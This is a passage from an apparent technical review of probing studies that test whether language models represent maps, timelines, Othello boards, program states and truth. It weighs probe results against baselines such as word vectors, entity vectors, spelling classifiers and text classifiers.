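In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found only limited geographical information in earlier language models, which predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to model size, because the largest of those models had 345 million weights. Their own lists were much longer, but they did not test word vectors on them. Barenholtz did so for the worldwide places and the historical figures. For the places, R-squared averaged over latitude and longitude was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. For the figures' year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively.

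To see what the probes might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in one part of the world. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". Deleting the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors lowered the R-squared for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as deleting directions spanned by comparable random words. Deleting the directions for words like "north" and "south" lowered it no more than the random deletion did.

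Llama-2-7B still does much better than these averages, and neither combining a name's tokens nor having more activations is enough to explain the difference. The model splits names into several tokens and has combined them by the last one, which is the only one the probe reads. But averaging the model's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gives only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. When Barenholtz compressed the activations to 300 numbers, the length of the word vectors, the scores were still 0.86 and 0.87.

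A better candidate is that Llama-2 identifies which place or person the whole name refers to. Wikipedia2Vec, a relative of Word2Vec, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are fixed, like word vectors, but London in England and London in Ontario have different ones. Barenholtz matched them to 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and compared all the methods on these items alone. In the table, "order within countries" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude.

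| Source of the vectors | Places: R-squared | Places: median error | Order within countries | Figures: R-squared | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
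| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz concludes that entity vectors close most of the gap between GloVe and Llama-2. For year of death, the difference in R-squared between entity vectors and Llama-2 is within the margin of error. For places, entity vectors close about 70% of the gap in R-squared but only 38% in median error, so the conclusion holds only for the first measure.

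The entity vectors and Pythia have almost the same R-squared, yet Pythia's median error is half as large. Because errors are squared, placing one town on the wrong continent lowers R-squared more than many errors of a few hundred kilometres. Pythia must therefore be fairly accurate about most places and badly wrong about some, perhaps because it confuses one place with another. The entity vectors rarely produce such large errors, but their positions are generally less precise.

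The entity vectors also have an advantage in this comparison because each is already matched to a particular place or person, while Llama-2 has to work out the identity from the name. The vectors and the list of places also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the identity is known. They don't show that Llama-2 itself looks up such associations.

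### Predictors that know only the country or the century

To find out what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz used oracles, which are predictors that receive one true fact about each item. The country oracle receives a place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data. The century oracle does the same for year of death. How well an oracle can do follows from splitting the variance of the target Y by group G:

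Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

The first term is the variance between groups, and the second is the average variance within them. The country oracle can account only for the first term, which makes up 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. This gives it a higher R-squared than any Llama-2 model. For year of death, centuries account for 99.6% of the variance.

Barenholtz infers that the language models do better mainly because they more often put a place in the right country or a person in the right century. Richer word associations could also explain this, since places in a country share a language, a currency and institutions. Even Llama-2 orders places poorly within countries, where a map should help most.

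However, the oracle scores can't show whether Llama-2 has a map or only a set of country labels. Nearly all the variance lies between countries, so any improvement in R-squared has to come mostly from there, even if it is due to a better map. The country oracle also includes the location of every country, which is a large part of what a map contains. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction from Llama-2 with the average prediction for its true country, R-squared rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. That rise would be expected if the model had only country labels, but averaging would also remove the random errors of a noisy map.

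The argument is weaker still for dates. No method orders people well within a century (the highest correlation is 0.14), but half of Llama-2's predictions are off by more than 84 years, and with errors that large, even a genuine timeline would give almost no order within a century. To predict the right century, a probe must also put the centuries in order. A timeline would support this, but an unordered set of labels would not, unless the probe learned the order from its training data.

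### Removing what word vectors predict

A more direct way to compare two representations is to remove from one whatever the other predicts. Barenholtz fitted a linear formula that predicts the activations A from the word vectors S, using only the training items, and subtracted the prediction:

residual = A − SB

Here B is the matrix of fitted weights. A new probe was then trained to predict the coordinates from the residual. The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's performance. For Llama-2-7B, R-squared for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the word vectors. For year of death, it fell from 0.78 to about 0.3.

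Two controls rule out simpler reasons for the fall in scores. Barenholtz removed the same share of variance along random directions to test whether any deletion of that size would have a similar effect. A second control repeated the fitting procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong names, to test whether the procedure itself removed location by accident. Neither control changed the scores much.

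Llama-2 and the word vectors thus share most of the information that the probe uses. But both identify a place's country, and that alone would be enough to explain the result. Barenholtz therefore also removed the part of each place's activations that its country predicts, which reduced R-squared to at most 0.01. The remaining activations still contained some information about position within countries. A new probe trained on them had within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe on the same items.

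A probe can order places this well with an R-squared near zero because only 3% to 4% of the total variance lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 there adds only about 0.01 to R-squared (0.55² × 0.04). For the same reason, the ordinary probe gains little by getting the order within a country right, and its weights mostly serve to separate countries. Llama-2's activations therefore contain more information about where a place lies in its country than the first probe suggested.

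Removing what the word vectors predict beyond country lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. A linear formula can therefore predict part of the order within countries from word vectors, but not most of it. Country labels can't produce this order, so it is better evidence for Llama-2 than the total score. Labels for provinces or states still could, and entity vectors might predict more of it than averaged word vectors do.

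For historical figures, the within-century correlation was only 0.13, and removing what the word vectors predict lowered it to 0.03.

### Whole continents and periods missing from training

If Llama-2 had a map on which longitude ran in a straight line, a probe trained on four continents should also work on the fifth. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out each of five continents in turn. R-squared over all the held-out predictions was negative for every method, so predicting the average would have been better. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, half of Llama-2's predictions for places there were wrong by more than 152 degrees of longitude.

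Gurnee and Tegmark got better results when they left out countries instead of continents, because most countries have neighbours in the training data. A probe tested on a missing continent has to extrapolate, which is hard even if the model has a good map. If a model encodes position as a sum of waves, as Karkada and colleagues predict for word vectors, a probe fitted to one part of the map will usually be wrong elsewhere. The failure is therefore evidence against a single straight direction for longitude that holds worldwide, but not against every kind of map. Success would have been strong evidence that Llama-2 has a map, but the failure leaves the question open.

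The language models did somewhat better with dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with about the same number of people and left one period out of training at a time. R-squared was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The entity vectors matched Llama-2 when the test and training figures came from the same periods, but they transferred less well to a missing period. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, a period with training data on both sides, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe. The advantage is modest, but it is the kind one would expect if the language models had learned a timeline.

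### What the spelling of a name gives away

Garg computed a floor for each of the six lists by training classifiers on spelling alone. The classifiers learned from the same training names as the probes, but received only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The last two columns of the table give the share of the headroom, the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 1, that the Llama-2 probes recovered.

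| Names | Floor from spelling | Share recovered, Llama-2-7B | Share recovered, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For places worldwide, spelling alone accounts for two thirds of the probes' raw score, but the probes still score well above it. The floor for songs, films and books is low, possibly because the creators of the test items don't appear in the training data, so the classifiers can't use what they learned about creators' names.

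In New York, the probes may have found nothing beyond what is in the text. The floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The probe score for Llama-2-7B is 0.22, below this interval, and the score for Llama-2-70B is 0.36, inside it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model had the biggest relative advantage on this list. Garg points out that the larger model may instead make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. The near-failure on missing boroughs fits this explanation.

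A Transformer can encode the layout of a city in much more detail. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe on a model's features for Manhattan street intersections predicted the coordinates of held-out intersections with an R-squared of 0.988, compared with about 0.53 for the same model with random weights. Country labels can't explain this result because all the intersections are in Manhattan. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these coordinates, but they report separate evidence that it uses spatial information to head towards a goal.

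### Why the baselines disagree

The share of the score that seems to need a language model depends on the baseline. If the ceiling is 1, Llama-2-7B recovers about 76% of the headroom for places above averaged GloVe vectors, 70% above spelling and roughly half above entity vectors. For year of death, the shares are 57%, 46% and 10%. (The figures for entity vectors come from the items that have one, which are easier for every method.)

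Each baseline includes information that the others lack. The spelling classifiers use only the training names, but they have access to every letter and can learn from tens of thousands of examples. Word vectors draw on billions of words of text, but they reduce each name to 300 numbers, and between 8% and 15% of the place names contain no word that has a vector. Entity vectors add the identity of the place or person.

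Llama-2's margin over the spelling baseline comes partly from ordinary word associations, which the spelling classifiers had no chance to learn. Its margin over the word-vector baseline comes partly from spelling cues that the vectors miss. A baseline that combined letters and word vectors would probably score higher than either, leaving a smaller share for Llama-2. The 70% in the comparison with spelling is therefore not the share of Llama-2's score that comes from a map.

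### A map or better associations?

Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that a model stores reference points at several scales and represents a place as a combination of the nearest ones. This structure would lie partway between the two readings. A few reference points would amount to something close to Barenholtz's coarse sorting by country, while many, with the right distances between them, would form a map. The question for any particular model would then be how closely spaced its reference points are.

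The evidence suggests that Llama-2-7B represents location more finely than by country. Its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors', even though it must infer which place each name refers to, and it orders places within countries better. But the model was trained on far more text than Wikipedia contains. Fixed vectors fitted to all of that text might also be more precise, so the comparison does not show that processing in context explains the difference.

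Testing larger models could settle more of this, but Barenholtz probed none larger than Llama-2-7B, and no later study appears to have compared a larger model with static vectors in this way. Studies of larger models use other controls or none. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille trained linear probes on 100 French cities and tested them on 900 others, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At standard precision, accuracy tended to improve with size up to 32 billion weights. The larger models ran only in a compressed form, which harmed the results. These probes, which used the final layer, did better when the prompt asked about the city's location, unlike the probes on Llama-2's middle layers.

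When Decoupes and Guille asked the models for coordinates directly, a Mistral model with 24 billion weights was off by only 87 km on average. All the cities are in one country, so sorting by country cannot explain this accuracy. The model may have learned the coordinates as text, since they appear in many reference works. Some smaller models left out the minus sign of western longitudes, which moved cities in Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian. This mistake suggests that the coordinates were learned as text, because a system that read its answers off a map would be unlikely to make it.

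Tests that start from coordinates rule out help from place names. In *GPSBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 linked coordinates to the right country 81% of the time and to the right city 13% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 23%. There are many more cities than countries, so some of this drop would occur with any imperfect map. Small random changes to the coordinates had little effect on accuracy, so the models probably had not just memorised particular strings of digits.

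*How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* asked models whether evenly spaced points on the globe were land or water, and coloured a map from each model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one of the better maps, according to Willison (2025). The question contains no name, so neither the spelling floor nor averaged word vectors apply.

Research on dates has a similar gap. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) defined a time axis as the difference between the vectors of early and late texts, and found that American presidential speeches fall along it in roughly chronological order. Their control for news articles builds the axis from randomly chosen articles. This tests whether the order could be noise, but not whether a list of the words in each text would produce the same order, which it might well do when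 every period has its own names and events.

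## Game boards and program states

The baselines for Llama-2's map disagree because nobody knows exactly how much a city's name and word associations reveal about its location. Artificial tasks, such as board games and simple programming languages, avoid this problem because researchers can compute the true state after every step. The input fully determines that state, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Researchers can also give a baseline everything except the one computation they want to credit to the network.

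### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each square has its own token, except the four centre squares, which already have discs on them at the start, so there are 60 tokens for moves. Nothing in the tokens shows which squares are neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

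The version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the seventh of the eight layers, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 26.2% for a network with random weights. Linear probes at the same layer misclassified 22.2% for the trained network and 28.7% for the one with random weights.

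The random network retains a good deal of information about which moves occurred. If the nonlinear probe could easily learn the rules of Othello from its own training data, it should have done well on that network too, but the probe's hidden layer lowered the error by only 2.5 points. It is still possible that the trained network stores the moves in a more convenient form and the probe computes the colour changes itself.

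Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the network uses the board that the probe finds. They repeatedly adjusted the activations x for the latest move,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error relative to a board with one disc changed and α is the size of the step. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

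This test is much more specific than moving the activations for Osaka towards Japan's coordinates and finding that the model names the right country more often, because the altered board determines exactly which moves the network should start and stop predicting. A network that relied only on the list of moves would be unlikely to pass the test on impossible boards, since no list of legal moves leads to them.

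### What a flip adds

Two moves show the difference between recording moves and tracking the board. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White plays C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it white. This leaves white on C4, D4 and E4, and black on C5, D5 and E5.

Someone who remembered who placed each disc but ignored the flips would have the wrong colour for D4 and D5. With only two of six discs wrong, most of black's apparent options for the next move would be illegal:

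| Board | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| True board | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| Board without flips | B4, C3, D6, E3, F4 |

Garg set a baseline by training classifiers on summaries of the move record, computed without simulating any flips. Classifiers trained on the richest summary, which includes who placed each disc and how long ago, reach an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for always guessing the most common state. The linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT scores 0.74, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network has computed the flips.

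The floor is a harder test than the random network, on which Li and colleagues' probes were about 74% accurate. But most of the floor's accuracy comes from identifying empty squares, and it is only 64% accurate on occupied ones.

### Mine and theirs

The linear probe failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white.

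The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can't convert "mine" into "black", even if the activations contain both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × p = +1. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them, while a probe with a hidden layer can do the conversion.

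Garg repeated the comparison with the new labels. The table shows what share of the headroom linear probes recover as the floor gets richer.

| What the floor's classifiers receive | Floor, black/white | Share recovered | Floor, mine/theirs | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| The above, plus the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
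| The above, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear mine/theirs probe scores 0.99, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the richest baseline. Garg also tested what the activations add to the record of who placed each disc, as in conditional probing. Adding them raised a linear probe's score from 0.81 to 0.99 for mine/theirs labels but did not improve it for black/white labels. Testing only black/white labels with linear probes would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network doesn't track flips.

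Garg's nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.89, which is 45% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, but it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would be roughly 90% of the way from the same floor.

A similar problem with labels arises in Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), linear probes for the contents of single cells levelled off at 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a given row, column or box contained a given digit were perfect for all 243 combinations, presumably because Sudoku's rules concern rows, columns and boxes.

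A researcher who tries enough ways of labeling the board may find one that works by accident. Interventions make this unlikely for Othello. When Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations, errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Adding the direction for "empty", to erase a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Their random-network baseline is less informative because its accuracy, about 35%, is lower than one would get by calling every square empty.

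### Programs with altered meanings

Garg's floor comes from a baseline that isn't given the flips. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, instead changed the rules and kept the activations the same. Their programs steer a robot around an 8×8 grid with obstacles, using five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

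A Transformer with 350 million weights was trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program came after five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote each command and trained probes to predict the robot's state at that point. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the largest nonlinear probe.

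These scores have an obvious rival explanation. The activations might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might learn to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. To test it, they proceeded as follows:

1. Keep the network's programs and the activations it produced while writing them.
2. Give the commands new meanings.
3. Run the same programs again from the same starting grids, which gives a new sequence of states.
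4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.

They used two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right turns. "Adversarial" changes all five commands, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left, for example. Suppose a robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move":

| Meanings | Final position | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
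| Original | One square east | East |
| Flip | One square west | West |
| Adversarial | One square north | West |

If the activations contain only the grids and commands, a probe should learn one set of command meanings about as easily as another. If they contain the robot's actual state, the original meanings are easier to learn, because the probe can read that state directly but has to translate it to fit the new meanings. A control task with random labels could not test this, because the labels would no longer follow from the commands step by step.

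| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Smaller nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings. For the linear probe, the advantage over the flipped meanings grew as the network got better at writing correct programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents some of what its programs do. The advantage probably understates how much the network represents, since a probe that can read the robot's true state can partly translate it into the flipped one by reflecting the path.

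But the larger nonlinear probe's score drops only from 82.3% to 76.1% with adversarial meanings that the network never encountered, and by less than 2 points with the flipped meanings. Most of the 82.3% therefore can't count as evidence that the network itself represents the robot's state.

The adversarial meanings may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the network. Under the original meanings, picking up or putting down a marker doesn't change the robot's position or direction, so a probe can ignore two of the five commands. Under the adversarial meanings, all five commands move or turn the robot.

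Both new versions have a subtler problem, which is that the text before each program includes the final grids, and Jin and Rinard computed these with the original meanings. If the activations merely contained a copy of these grids, they would help a probe guess the robot's position under the original meanings more than under the new ones. One could test for this by giving a baseline classifier the final grids along with the starting grids and commands.

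Jin and Rinard also found signs that the network plans ahead. The larger nonlinear probe predicted the robot's state two commands later with 77.3% accuracy, slightly better than assuming that the true current state would not change (75.6%). But it did worse than the same assumption one command ahead (79.2% against 83.9%). The experiment changed the probe's labels, not the network's activations, so it doesn't show that the network uses the robot's state to choose commands. The evidence from Othello is stronger on this point.

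### A board tracked by many local rules

Even a network that tracks the board might lack a general procedure for flipping discs. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of heuristics. One of its neurons, for example, implements the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This is a reasonable guess because a legal move must trap at least one disc, but the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours.

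Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree. Each prediction used the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R-squared above 0.7. Deleting neurons of this kind seriously damaged the network's predictions, but replacing them with their trees left the predictions largely intact.

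To test individual rules, the researchers switched off the neurons whose trees respond to a particular line of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, this lowered the network's probability for the move by 0.062 on average when that line made it legal, and by 0.031 when only a different line did. The probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.8% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the rules their trees describe, but other parts of the network must contribute too.

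A network can both apply local rules and represent the board. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a disc along at least one of the eight lines from its square, so any correct program has to check separate lines. The trees of Singh and colleagues also take the board state as input, which suggests that the later layers apply local rules to a board state that the earlier layers have computed.

The objection is stronger when applied to how the network updates the board. Rules that ignore colour will sometimes be wrong, and a baseline made of them might score well above Garg's floor. Garg acknowledges that a floor with approximate flips would be higher. However, some of the mechanism may be more general. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar on circuits that track changes of ownership across moves and do not follow local rules.

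The network also seems to use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onward, in which one layer predicted all the legal moves correctly before any layer represented the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in this half of the game, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11 per position, so the network appears to combine shortcuts with the board.

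### One board in several games

A network that has abstracted the board from the moves should be able to reuse that abstraction when the rules or the tokens change. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of Othello and modified versions of it. One version kept the logic of Othello but changed the token for each square.

The probe directions for the two vocabularies were as dissimilar as random ones, with a cosine of about 0.03. Aligning them with a single rotation per layer raised the cosine to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. When Chawla and colleagues rotated the activations of an ordinary game midway through the network, the network predicted the right moves in the other vocabulary almost perfectly.

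This is close to semantic abstraction, which requires a representation that persists when the wording changes. But the games differed only in their tokens, so a network that had learned the same local rules for both would also pass the test.

Another version of Othello flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Probe directions from standard Othello worked almost as well as this version's own for editing its boards.

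To test whether the network identifies which game is being played, Chawla and colleagues compared probes on its activations with a probe given only the list of moves and their positions in the game. Probes on the first four layers were no more accurate than the move-list probe, but probes on the last four were, at about 90%. Moving the layer 5 activations along a direction that distinguishes the games shifted the predicted moves towards the other game.

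A third version has much looser rules. If a long list of moves is legal in both this version and standard Othello, it almost certainly comes from standard Othello. For such lists, probes recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the alternative board with only 67%. The network apparently doesn't maintain a board that would rarely help it predict a move.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. The models' activations could be aligned closely with one another, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence for a world model than probing results. But networks trained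 on the same games could also converge on the same shortcuts, so the alignment does little to counter the objection about local rules.

### Different moves, same board

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. In a coherent model of the game, the order of the earlier moves should then make no difference to anything that depends only on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe. It examines how a network generalises when it learns something new:

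1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to every possible board.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of move sequences, each labelled with the number for its board.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random assignments.

Let m(x) be the prediction for sequence x and φ(x) the board it leads to. The two scores are based on

same-board score: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

different-board score: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

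and the results are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs both, since one that always predicts 0 gets a perfect same-board score. Vafa and colleagues tested five designs, each with and without earlier training on Othello moves. The table shows three of them.

| Design | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
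|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Training the Transformer to predict Othello moves did not improve its same-board score and lowered the other score. An untrained Transformer can score well because any two sequences that produce the same board contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that mostly ignores order will treat them alike without computing which discs flip.

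Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained networks group boards by their legal moves. In all five designs, predictions for two different boards were more alike if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

This is hard to reconcile with a complete and general model of the game, but it doesn't contradict the probes and edits on Othello-GPT. The probes show that the board can be read from the activations, and the edits show that the network uses it to choose moves. The inductive bias test measures whether the network relies on the board when it learns a new task. The activations also contain the order of the moves and much else, and fine-tuning on a few examples may pick up any of it. Small errors may also matter, since a probe with 99.6% accuracy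 per square still gets about one square wrong in every four boards.

Networks that scored better on the test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. In a separate experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R-squared above 0.9999. When they then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them was different for each of five samples of solar systems.

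A network's training games may also affect how coherent its model is. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of Othello networks' moves with other legal moves. The network trained on championship games then produced mostly invalid games. It also predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have these problems, perhaps because random play covers far more unusual positions.

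Even that network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58, though the network's top prediction can still be legal almost every time. They also inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the activations moved from one step to the next. This distance distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUC of about 0.68, without a trained probe. The network therefore tends to process a game differently after an illegal move, but the distances for legal and illegal moves overlap considerably, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether the difference affects the network's predictions.

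## True statements and user attributes compared with the text itself

No simple rule determines from the words of a sentence whether it is true, whereas a program can compute the correct Othello board from the moves. The words can still predict the label, because the test set's writer may use some words more often with one label than with the other. To check for this, researchers train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probe trained on activations.

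Such a classifier turns each text into a list of counts, one for every word, pair of neighbouring words or short letter sequence in the training data. Most versions then apply TF-IDF weighting, which, like latent semantic analysis, gives less weight to terms that appear in many texts. It multiplies a term's count by roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the term. A linear formula with one weight per term then usually classifies the text. Like the spelling classifiers for place names, this method draws only on its training examples, not on word associations in a large body of text.

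### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models represent the truth of a statement. They wrote several sets of simple statements, each with its own template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". For other sets, they inserted "not" into these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

To find where a model might store the truth of a statement, they asked it to judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its activations with those for the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true". Their simplest probe reads these activations along the direction

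θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

where the two terms are the average activations for true and false statements. By changing activations along such directions, Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They conclude that large enough language models represent truth along a linear direction.

The probe may detect probable text rather than truth. For the plain statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the statement. For the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets must therefore use something other than probability.

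Garg trained text classifiers on eleven of these datasets. On seven, their accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.56, where guessing gives about 0.5. It was 0.65 for Spanish translations and 0.62 for a set of miscellaneous claims, but 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". Comparing numbers is easy for a linear formula, which can compute

score = v(first number) − v(second number)

with values v learned from the labels. Word pairs such as "than seventy" show which number comes second. High accuracy within these two datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth.

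Transfer between datasets is a better test because cues from one template rarely help with another. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on one kind of statement and tested on another.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
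| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the text classifier was bound to fail because it could not learn from its training data that *nariz* means "nose". Word vectors covering both languages would be a harder baseline to beat, because they might place the two words close together.

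But word associations alone can't explain the second row. Let a be +1 if the two things named in a statement belong together and −1 if they don't, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true when a × n = +1. A linear probe can't multiply a by n, as with the black and white discs in Othello, so the activations must already contain something close to the product. This is good evidence that the network combines the association with the negation, and does so similarly for cities and Spanish words.

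### Probes that fail on negation

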